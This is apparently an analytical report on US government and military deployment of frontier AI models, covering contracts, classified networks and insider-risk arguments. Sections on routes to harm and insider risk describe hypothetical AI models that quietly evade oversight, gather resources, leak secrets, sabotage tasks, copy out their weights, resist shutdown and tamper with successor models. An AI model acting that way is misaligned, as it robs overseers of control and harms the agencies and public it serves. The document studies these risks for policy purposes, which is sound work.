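# Government and national-security use of frontier AI as a third setting for catastrophic risk

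## Developers' own use, commercial products and government networks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. In 2026 the best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Developers use these models in-house and sell them to the public. Since 2024, US defense and intelligence agencies have also used them, including on classified networks.

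Debate about catastrophic risk from AI, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, has mostly focused on developers' internal use of their models and the products they sell. Government networks are a newer setting, and it isn't obvious which of those two they resemble.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, for instance to write code or run research. Commercial deployment offers a model as a product to the public or to businesses. Government deployment supplies a model to a public body, whether for paperwork in a civilian department or for intelligence analysis on a classified network.

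Developers' own use, commercial products and government networks can overlap. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities, and released it for defensive security work rather than to the general public. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic briefed senior officials before it made the model available outside the company, and later extended access to government partners. By May 1 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was reportedly using Mythos while the public still could not (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). In having this early access, some officials were more like Anthropic's own staff than its ordinary customers.

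Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims that its developer or user did not intend. The order just mentioned comes from Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025). It includes a related point that neither side disputed, that large language models "can produce responses that diverge from the goals of the people that trained them" and that the risk grows when a model acts as an agent with little human supervision. This is a weaker claim than misalignment, since a response can diverge through error, without the model pursuing an unintended aim.

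### How the Pentagon grades data and clears systems

Controlled unclassified information is not classified, but the government still limits who may see, handle and share it. The classified levels above it include Secret, for information whose disclosure could seriously damage national security, and Top Secret, for information whose disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage.

The Pentagon keeps separate networks for different classification levels. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, NIPRNet is unclassified and connects to the internet, SIPRNet handles classified information, and JWICS carries top-secret material. SIPRNet and JWICS are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks.

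Impact Levels (IL) grade cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they hold. IL4 and the higher IL5 are for controlled unclassified information, and IL6 is for secret data. IL7 covers top-secret and other highly sensitive information, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, though Breaking Defense calls it a "semi-official" term. Oracle claims that its government cloud supports Impact Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 and "Top Secret and Special Access Programs" environments, but does not list a level 7 (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). An announcement that a model may run at IL7 is therefore vaguer than one about IL5 or IL6.

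Accreditation is the official finding that a system is secure enough for data of a given sensitivity, and it requires several layers of approval. Anthropic's case is the clearest public example. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, authorized Claude for unclassified work up to IL5. Each new model needs its own approval. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

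Months can pass between a signed agreement and a working deployment. The Pentagon arranged with OpenAI in early February 2026 to put ChatGPT on its unclassified platform, but the model did not go live there until August 31. The process for deploying models on classified networks is unsettled enough that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, ordered a study of it in a memo in October. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*, Michael wants to know how vendors get network access and accounts, what physical facilities they need, and whether one authorization could serve several military departments.

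Ordinary customers send requests over the internet to computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, but an air-gapped network has no outside connection, so it needs a copy of the model on hardware inside it. The copy does not change after delivery, and in Claude's case a newer version has to replace it. Cloud companies build separate data-center regions for classified work, so a model can run in the cloud and still be air-gapped.

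### Who stands between the developer and the user

Developers often supply agencies through other companies. Government customers could use two earlier models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon Web Services, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*. The other main route was Palantir, a data-analytics company whose Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's primary platform for organizing intelligence. Claude was one component of Maven, so an analyst using Claude was working in Palantir's software.

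The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's part in deployment ended when it delivered the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. It was the platform partners that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, the contract terms on what a customer may not do. Other contractors built Claude into their own products, or used it to make them, and sold those products to the government. A list of direct contracts will therefore undercount the places where a model is used.

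### Civilian offices, unclassified platforms and classified networks

Whether government use resembles developers' internal use or an ordinary commercial product may depend on the part of government. Vincent (2026) noted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that even within the Pentagon, suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ between classified systems and the unclassified platform.

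Civilian agencies are the government users most like ordinary business customers, and some have used the same products. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners sorted out the access. Claude was widely used across civilian government. When President Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic in February 2026, those that moved to do so included the Treasury, the State Department, Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Civilian agencies' work can also be high-stakes. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear weapons stockpile, was among the agencies that moved to drop Anthropic, and it told its teams to pause work that used Claude.

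GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's department-wide platform for unclassified work, cleared to IL5. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok named ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). About 3 million military and civilian staff have access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). The platform is structured like a very large corporate account, with custom versions of commercial products behind a government login.

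Models on classified networks can be special builds, and far fewer people have access to them. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national-security customers, is open only to people who work in classified environments. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), Anthropic advertised that these models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and handle intelligence documents, relevant foreign languages and cybersecurity data better than its standard models. It also said they had undergone the same safety testing as every other Claude model, a claim that outsiders have little means of checking.

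### What the Pentagon has bought

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million under each agreement, according to the announcement reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*. Actual payments may be much lower.

The contracts became public through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, which produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on these documents. All four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses that ranged from logistics and military intelligence to "warfighting". They also agreed to work closely with the Pentagon, which could share briefings on missions and threats, along with test datasets for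 military tasks. The companies would brief officials on their models' performance and likely future direction, join tabletop simulations of crises, and forecast the risks that future models might pose. Later versions of the contracts added more deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions.

Sources disagree about the length of OpenAI's agreement. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) describes it as a one-year contract won in June 2025. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), which is based on the released contract documents, gives two years. The two-year figure looks better supported because it comes from those documents and matches the term the court found for Anthropic's agreement.

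Until February 2026, Claude was the only model from these four companies used in the Pentagon's classified workflows. Anthropic refused to extend its agreement without contractual bans on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and on February 27 OpenAI signed an amendment opening classified networks to its models. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only arrangement in which security-cleared OpenAI engineers help the government. The amended contract allows those engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. On March 2 OpenAI added that the agreement does not cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, which would need a new agreement.

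On May 1, 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to deploy AI on IL6 and IL7 networks "for lawful operational use". The seven were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI. The Pentagon added Oracle within hours. Michael said he had assembled a mix of proprietary model developers, open-source suppliers and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon so that the Pentagon would not depend on a single partner.

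Headlines overstated what the announcement established. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight were still finalizing contract details, and the department did not disclose payments or dates of availability. DefenseScoop could not confirm whether all eight were already authorized to run on classified networks. Two months later, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the department had provided "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics".

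As of December 2026, the evidence that a company's models are used on classified networks is strongest for OpenAI and xAI. Michael told reporters in September that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that Maven users had started using ChatGPT and Grok. Google also has an agreement for classified networks, but there is less evidence of how much Gemini is used on them.

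On October 5 the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. People familiar with the work had told the BBC that Claude was still in use the week before. On November 20 CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, and he gave a narrower answer, saying it was not used "for sort of war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. The quotation is from Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a weak secondhand source, so the wording may be inexact. Neither statement makes clear whether the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, has stopped its reported use of Mythos.

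| Date | Offering | Where it runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Claude in use at US defense and intelligence agencies | Government systems, including classified work | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California; MyJoyOnline |
| March 2025 | Pentagon begins using Claude Gov | Partner platforms | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| June 2025 | Anthropic announces Claude Gov publicly | Classified environments | Anthropic |
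| July 2025 | Prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, up to $200 million each | Across the Pentagon | Intelligence Community News; The Intercept |
| August 2025 | GSA agreement to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government | Executive, legislative and judicial offices | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| December 2025 | GenAI.mil opens with Gemini | Unclassified, IL5 | DefenseScoop; Edwards |
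| February 27, 2026 | OpenAI's agreement for classified work | Classified networks, cloud only | OpenAI; The Intercept |
| May 1, 2026 | Agreements with eight companies | IL6 and IL7 | Breaking Defense |
| August 31, 2026 | ChatGPT and Grok join GenAI.mil | Unclassified, IL5 | Vincent |
| October 5, 2026 | Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products | Whole department | MyJoyOnline |

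### Outside the United States

American developers also work with allied governments. In national-security principles published in July 2026, OpenAI listed cyber-defense partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Helping a government defend its networks is narrower than putting a model on its classified networks, and the list is not evidence that any of these partners has put a model on theirs.

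## The argument that government use is a distinct source of risk

The case for treating government use as a source of catastrophic risk borrows heavily from an older worry about what AI companies do with their own models. In outline it runs:

1. A model can do more harm the wider its authorized access (the data, tools and decisions that people have opened to it) and the weaker the people watching it.
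2. Internal deployment is dangerous because it combines wide access with weak oversight.
3. Government networks, and classified ones above all, combine them too.
4. So government use carries catastrophic risk for much the same reasons as internal deployment, and safeguards designed for products on the open market will miss a lot of it.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, gave an early and detailed version of the first two steps in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. A developer can run a model internally before adding the safeguards that a public product gets, and can let it read and change the code that trains its successors. Stix and colleagues expected internal safeguards to be weaker because safeguards often make a model less capable, and because a company has less reputation at stake in a tool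 that only its staff use. They called this speculative because outsiders knew so little about internal use.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that frontier companies use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, in their own research. It also cites a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. The paper's main worry is that internal use leaves few traces. Customers complain about public products, journalists write about them and researchers test them, but outsiders learn only what a company discloses about its internal ones. For contrast, the paper cites US nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time.

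Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* states the third step most directly. The research group argues that the checks on military, intelligence, surveillance and police powers are already weak. Much of the work is secret, and legislatures often lack the access and capacity to follow it. Contracts often require zero data retention, so the developer keeps no record of prompts and answers. Patel (2025), reviewing the law professor Ashley Deeks's book *The Double Black Box*, explains that the title refers to the use of opaque AI inside secret programs. Few people can explain why a model gave a particular answer, and secrecy prevents most of them from examining the answers given in these programs.

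Forethought thinks governments pose a unique problem, beyond those of internal deployment in general, because of their size and their monopoly on the legitimate use of violence. Unlike a model that acts only with a company's powers, one working for an army or a security service takes part in bombing, spying and imprisonment.

### Four routes to harm

A misaligned model could use the access its operators gave it against them. Stix and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that tells a capable model to improve AI research and gives it more resources as it succeeds. Ethics reviews and legal checks slow the model down, so it finds quiet ways around them. Each success reinforces this habit, until gathering resources and avoiding oversight become goals in themselves. The scenario doesn't involve a government, but an agency could also give a model an open-ended task and broad permissions, with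 procedures that get in its way.

Misalignment is harder to define in an agency than in a company, because the developer and the user are different parties. Pistillo and Stix (2025) point out in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* that a model can follow its developer's intentions and still act against those of its government user. A model trained to protect privacy might refuse to help gather intelligence. An open refusal would be an inconvenience, but covertly sending the material to journalists or to company staff without clearances would be a leak.

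Officials could also use a perfectly obedient model to seize or abuse power. Coups have usually needed many people to cooperate, and Stix and colleagues argue that a small group with privileged access to a very capable system could do without most of them. Their example is a company executive and a few trusted researchers, while Forethought describes a commander who uses military AI to take control of a country. Forethought cites several South Korean commanders who refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis as evidence that human reluctance can matter. It also expects more gradual damage, as AI removes the friction of a large bureaucracy and makes it easy to search data for grounds to prosecute political opponents.

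The South Korean case supports the claim that refusals protect democracies. But it is not evidence that governments will give commanders' jobs to models, which the argument about coups also assumes. The argument about surveillance assumes only that a model can process records faster than clerks can.

Guarding against a disloyal model can make it harder to guard against a disloyal official. An agency worried about insiders and anyone plotting a coup both want a model that does exactly what it's told. Forethought suggests "law-following AI", meaning models trained to follow the law as well as instructions. It concedes that people still have to work out which laws such a model should follow and how it should judge whether an action would break them.

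A model can do grave harm without being disloyal. Suppose staff ask it to interpret ambiguous signals during a crisis. It mistakes an exercise for preparations to attack, and the staff have only minutes to check. A commander puts forces on alert, and the other side reacts. Pistillo and Stix quote the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which acknowledged that a "lack of predictability" makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. Researchers have since tested how readily models escalate in simulated crises.

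Another route is theft, either of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model and are enough to run a copy of it) or of the developer's research secrets. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that the research organization RAND set out five security levels for AI developers in 2024. The lowest deters hobby hackers, and the highest is meant to hold off the world's most elite attackers. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level 2. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models.

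A government copy of a model's weights gives thieves one more target, but that copy may well be better protected on a classified network than the original is at the developer, so it's unclear whether government use makes theft more likely. Government use poses a clearer risk to government secrets. Pistillo and Stix note that the Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements involve fine-tuning models, or training them further, on the department's own data. Anyone who stole such a model might be able to extract some of that data.

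### The insider-risk memorandum

Insider risk is the danger that someone with authorized access harms the organization, on purpose or not. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI models in government. The June 2026 memorandum comes from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Apollo runs tests of the kind the memorandum recommends, so it has an interest in the conclusions.

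They reduce the official US definitions to a two-part test. An insider has authorized access to information, networks, people or other critical resources, and takes actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not.

The evidence offered for access includes models on IL6 and IL7 networks, agents that personnel have built on GenAI.mil, and the NSA's reported use of limited-release models to look for exploitable vulnerabilities. Some official definitions also count an insider's "special understanding" of an organization. A model gains that kind of knowledge when it scans the organization's network for weaknesses.

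For harmful action, they match behavior researchers have seen in experiments to categories security officers already use. Covertly reporting classified information to outsiders would be a leak. Tampering with a task or system would be sabotage, and a model that copied its weights out of a network might be committing theft of government property. One of their human examples is Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, who denied the city administrative control over parts of its network. A model that resisted shutdown would pose a similar problem.

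The paper concludes that the potential insider risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. This is right in the sense that a leaked cable does the same damage whoever leaked it, and the official definitions don't require malice. But the paper also cautions that misaligned behavior in controlled adversarial tests "does not necessarily entail" the same behavior in deployment. The two parts of its test therefore rest on different kinds of evidence. Agencies already give models access, but researchers have mostly had to provoke the misbehavior. The cases the paper cites from ordinary use, in which agents deleted emails, a company's database and a user's hard drive, look more like mistakes than deliberate betrayal.

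Counterintelligence officers can learn from decades of human cases, such as Robert Hanssen at the FBI and Ana Montes at the Defense Intelligence Agency, but the memorandum contains no comparable case of a model inside a government. "Functionally indistinguishable" fairly describes what a misaligned model could do with its access, but the evidence does not establish how often models would do it. For the same reason, I would discount the memorandum's further suggestion that models may pose a higher risk than people because insider programs exist only for people. That would follow only if models misbehaved about as often as people do.

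A Lawfare contributor observes that models, unlike human insiders, do not betray for money, ideology, coercion or ego, the motives that investigators look for. Every copy of a model may also share the same flaw, whereas a human traitor is one person. But an agency can test a model with thousands of staged temptations before giving it any access, which it can't do with an analyst. Pistillo and Stix compare such testing to a background check, which can turn up warning signs, but they know of no test that can guarantee a model's reliability.

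A more modest claim still holds despite the caveat. Because insider risk includes unwitting harm, a model that makes mistakes with secret material qualifies whether or not it has aims of its own. But a definition this broad would also cover a lot of ordinary software, which agencies handle through security testing rather than vetting. A model differs from that software because it has discretion. The Lawfare contributor holds that a model comes to occupy an "insider-like position" once an organization gives it tasks, access and discretion, which seems a better criterion.

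Existing insider programs may not cover AI models. Most of the US rules that Pistillo and colleagues reviewed, including a 2016 statute and a 2014 Pentagon instruction, refer to "a person", and the manual for cleared contractors defines an insider as "personnel". The National Insider Threat Policy concerns "actions by employees", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists*. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) reports that Britain's protective-security authority also began its 2023 definition with "any person".

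When the insider is a person, the rules as worded lead to a background investigation, continuous vetting and an early conversation if the person seems to be heading for trouble. They may contain no instruction for an agency to do anything equivalent for a model. The tests the court described in Anthropic's case would be more likely to catch a poor answer than a hidden aim.

The definition is easy to fix on paper. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from the British defense think tank, replaces "person" with "entity" and finds that the definition still works. US guidance has also changed since the memorandum. In September 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency updated its insider-threat guide for the first time since 2020. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that the new edition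 covers AI manipulation and machine identities, which are the accounts and credentials that software uses. The update narrows the gap, but it does not amend any statute or Pentagon instruction.

Besides new definitions, Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial tests under the conditions in which an agency will use a model, continuous monitoring after deployment, and controls that limit the damage from a model that gets past both. They also recommend that agencies decide in advance which behavior disqualifies a model from access.

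### Objections

Classified work already has clearances, logs and a chain of command. The government investigates people before giving them access to classified material, and its insider-threat policy requires routine monitoring of user activity on classified networks, as FAS reported. A classified network may therefore be monitored more closely than a developer's internal tools.

These controls are good at catching a user who copies files, but they are less suited to catching a model that leaves an important fact out of a summary, since a log of the files it opened would look normal. A chain of command also offers little protection when the unlawful order comes from the top. Forethought sees an opportunity for better oversight, because AI systems create records automatically and other systems can search those records for suspicious behavior. It wants Congress to require comprehensive logging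 of government AI use, with automatic alerts to oversight bodies outside the agency, because otherwise the logs stay with the people whose conduct may be in question.

Models on government networks often lag behind the frontier, which is another objection to treating government use as a distinct source of risk. Approvals are slow and copies on air-gapped networks are fixed, so an agency may be running a weaker model than the developer's own staff. But there are important exceptions. According to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the June 2026 executive order on AI, EO 14409, set up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities and a scheme for "trusted partners" to get early access. Forethought reads the order as giving some parts of government privileged access for up to 30 days before those partners. Lag is also a problem in itself, because an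 old copy keeps its known faults until someone replaces it.

The strongest objection to the argument is that government models do not build their successors. Stix and colleagues' most alarming scenarios depend on a feedback loop. Suppose that better algorithms normally cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. If a model raised that annual improvement from threefold to ninefold, the company would make a normal year's progress in six months (9^0.5 = 3). The improved model would then speed up work on the next one, and a scheming model could tamper with its successors along the way.

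An agency that only runs a finished model does not use it to develop the next one. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of the products a company later sells, and most government use is downstream of both. Two of the main reasons for fearing internal deployment, runaway progress and corrupted successor models, therefore don't apply to an agency that only runs a finished model. They would apply if a government took over a developer or ran its own frontier project, a possibility that Stix and colleagues mention but leave outside their analysis.

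Finally, a government may be only a demanding customer. OpenAI's account of its Pentagon agreement fits that view, because it describes terms that a large bank might also accept. OpenAI says it hosts its models in the cloud, sends engineers with security clearances, controls the safety stack (technical safeguards such as classifiers that flag or block requests), and can terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks it.

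This is OpenAI's description of its own deal, though, and in the same post it wrote that other AI labs had reduced or removed their guardrails for national-security work and relied mainly on usage policies. FAS's *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) argues that a company's red lines matter only if enforceable technical and contractual safeguards back them. In an exchange on *mass surveillance red lines and a crazy weekend*, one participant objected that zero data retention would stop the developer from learning about abuse, and that officials would not tell its engineers. The person replying agreed that the problem was real but argued that mass surveillance would require getting around the safeguards on a large scale without detection.

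In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) goes much further, predicting a permanent split between commercial AI and a classified track. He expects governments to favor open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because no supplier can withdraw them. The preprint makes many sweeping claims, and the Pentagon's continued use of ChatGPT and Grok is evidence against a complete split. He is right about the weights, however, because terminating a contract does little to a customer that already holds a working copy. A government, unlike a bank, can also change the law that determines what it may do with that copy.

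### Six features for comparing settings

Kwon and Casper compare internal and external deployment along six dimensions, including configuration, access and visibility to regulators. Adding government as a third setting makes it necessary to separate what the developer can see from what everyone else can see. A developer can observe its own internal use as closely as it likes, but may see nothing on a classified network. The six features below make that separation:

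- Access and authority: what the model can read and change, and how much weight its output carries in decisions.
- Model version and safeguards: which version is running, and which refusals, filters and classifiers come with it.
- The developer's view: how much of the use the company that built the model can see.
- The outside view: how much courts, legislators, journalists and independent researchers can see.
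- Ability to correct: how quickly someone can notice a fault, change or stop the model, and undo the damage.
- Scale: how many people and copies are at work, and how far a single fault spreads.

Suppose one model does three jobs. It writes code for training its successor at the company that built it, summarizes logistics files on an unclassified military platform, and, on a classified network, proposes targets for officers to approve. The entries below are what one would expect in a typical case.

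| Feature | Writing training code | Summarizing logistics files | Proposing targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and authority | Reads and changes the code behind future models | Reads sensitive supply records, changes little | Reads secret intelligence; its proposals can lead to deaths |
| Model version and safeguards | Newest version, sometimes helpful-only | Close to the commercial version | Possibly a special build with fewer refusals, possibly an older one |
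| The developer's view | As full as the developer wants | Depends on the contract | Little or none if air-gapped; more if the developer runs the safeguards |
| The outside view | Mostly what the company discloses | Some, through audits and records requests | Very little |
| Ability to correct | Quick, once someone notices | Quick; staff can redo a summary | Slow to update, and nobody can reverse a strike |
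| Scale | Few users, but a fault can pass into later models | Many users, mostly small errors | Few users, but possibly many proposals a day |

The logistics job is the most similar to commercial use. A shipping company could give the same model nearly the same work, and most mistakes would waste time and money. But supply records in bulk can reveal where a force is about to move.

The argument relies on training code and target proposals both having high stakes and little outside visibility. But they differ in who could catch a fault. The developer's engineers can inspect the training code, rerun the tests and discard a bad model before release. The people best able to recognize a fault in the target model may never see its output, and the officers who do see it may have little time to check. However, a fault in the target model stays on the networks that run it, while a fault in training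 code could reach every customer of the next model, including the military.

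## What government users do with the models

The logistics and targeting jobs in that comparison were hypothetical, but US officials have described real work similar to both. Most of the public evidence comes from these officials, many of whom run the programs they describe and want more money or users for them.

### Office work on GenAI.mil

Before GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, about 80,000 people at the Pentagon used generative AI. The platform passed one million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. It reached 1.3 million within five months, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, which draws on Reuters. Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million users at the start of September, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*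 repeated that figure in November.

These counts include anyone who has used the platform, even if only once. In June, Emil Michael, the under secretary, made the much stronger claim that a million and a half people were "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026)). The Pentagon's prompt count makes this very unlikely. Three weeks earlier, his office reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts per user since December, or two a week. At one prompt a day each, 1.5 million people would send 57 million prompts in 38 days.

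Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quotes a more believable estimate from Michael's deputy, James Mazol, who said about half a million of the 1.7 million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. The same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a claim of weekly use that is hard to reconcile with Mazol's figures. The 1.7 million figure was already three weeks old when Mazol repeated it, so the total may have grown, but probably not enough for two million people to be active in a single week.

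Some of the growth also reflects pressure from above. Vincent reported that the Navy made GenAI.mil its mandated platform. Jacob Glassman, a senior official in Michael's directorate, said that staff are "pressurized to use it". An unnamed official told Vincent that subordinates must run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

Officials describe mostly ordinary office work. Michael mentioned job descriptions and the annual reports that the Pentagon owes Congress. ChatGPT Mil, which joined the platform with Grok on August 31, is meant for document-heavy planning, policy, logistics and administration. Staff can use it to set up reusable assistants for jobs such as filling in travel forms. In June, the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO) moved its search tool for more than 50,000 defense policy documents onto the platform (CDAO, 2026). The Army has a separate chatbot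 that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs.

In most of these jobs, the model reads documents from a user or an approved library and returns text that the user can accept or reject. Michael compared the rules to those for a web browser. A large company would use the same product in much the same way, though the government's documents can be more sensitive and some of the output matters outside the department. Glassman told a short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil for a report to Congress, and its members called the result "the best report we've written in the past five years". Congress relies on such reports to oversee the department, so an error that staff missed could mislead lawmakers.

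Agents are harder to assess. An agent is a model set up to carry out a task in several steps, often with access to other software. Glassman said in April that staff had built 100,000 agents in two weeks (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026)), and by late June CDAO claimed "hundreds of thousands". Pistillo and colleagues note that these agents are cleared for IL5, so they can work with the Pentagon's most sensitive unclassified data.

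But in September another unnamed official told Vincent, "I can't build agents." The official also couldn't use GenAI.mil inside an email inbox or connect other software to it, and claimed to do four hours' work in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. Access may differ between offices. Many of the 100,000 agents may also be no more than saved instructions attached to a few documents. The totals don't distinguish an IL5 agent that can only read a folder from one that can send messages or change records under its own account, which is much more worrying.

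The claimed time savings have a similar problem, since they are estimates from people promoting the tools, and it's unclear whether they include time spent checking the output. Michael said a report to Congress that would take 200 hours of staff time could take five. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI task force, said an agent his team built with the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, and another cut a reporting process for the World Cup from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds (MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*). Glassman conceded that there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains.

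### Planning and logistics in Maven

The AI in Maven has access to far more than the AI in GenAI.mil. Maven brings satellite images, radar, ship and flight tracks and classified intelligence into one interface. Mazol said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). On October 1 the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves, on any network a user may access. Previously only selected units had it, and only on the classified SIPRNet (Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

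Maven dates from 2017, before chatbots, and much of its AI consists of computer-vision models that pick out objects in images, so a person can use it all day without using a frontier model. The figure most relevant to language models is the 6 million pages of text that officials say the system processes each day. If an analyst could read 300 pages a day, reading them all would take 20,000 analysts, so people can't be checking most of them.

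*Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of how a command uses Maven. US Transportation Command (Transcom) moves troops and cargo for the whole military. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, Transcom's leaders put data scientists on the floor of the operations center for the first time. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, asked them to deliver a first version of each tool within 24 hours. They built about 33 tools in two weeks.

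One tool read incoming State Department cables and summarized those likely to affect Transcom, such as those reporting that a country had restricted overflights. Another went through a day's aircraft movements and cargo flows so that the commander, General Randall Reed, could ask each morning what had happened. It answered in about 15 seconds. Samuelson said four or five people used to spend hours preparing that summary. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026), a secondhand account of the same interview, reports that about half of the 33 tools are still in use and that the team used a Palantir product that coordinates and retrains agents.

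Samuelson described Transcom tools that could read a great deal, but none that could redirect an aircraft. The tools had influence because they filtered what busy people saw. If the cable tool missed a cable about a closed airspace, the political adviser might never learn of it. The tools' development also resembled a developer's internal use more than a commercial purchase, because engineers sat beside the users, built something overnight and changed it as the users complained. This produces useful software quickly but leaves little time to test how it fails.

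### Targeting in Iran and Venezuela

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed on March 11 that US forces were using AI against Iran. According to DefenseScoop, he said in a video that "advanced AI tools" sifted data in seconds and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said that AI did the initial screening of incoming data, freeing analysts for verification and higher-level analysis. Hawkins's statement comes from a news report reposted by Jewish World Review, a weak source, but it is consistent with what Cooper said.

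Other officials have tied AI more closely to the strikes. According to Terrill, defense officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

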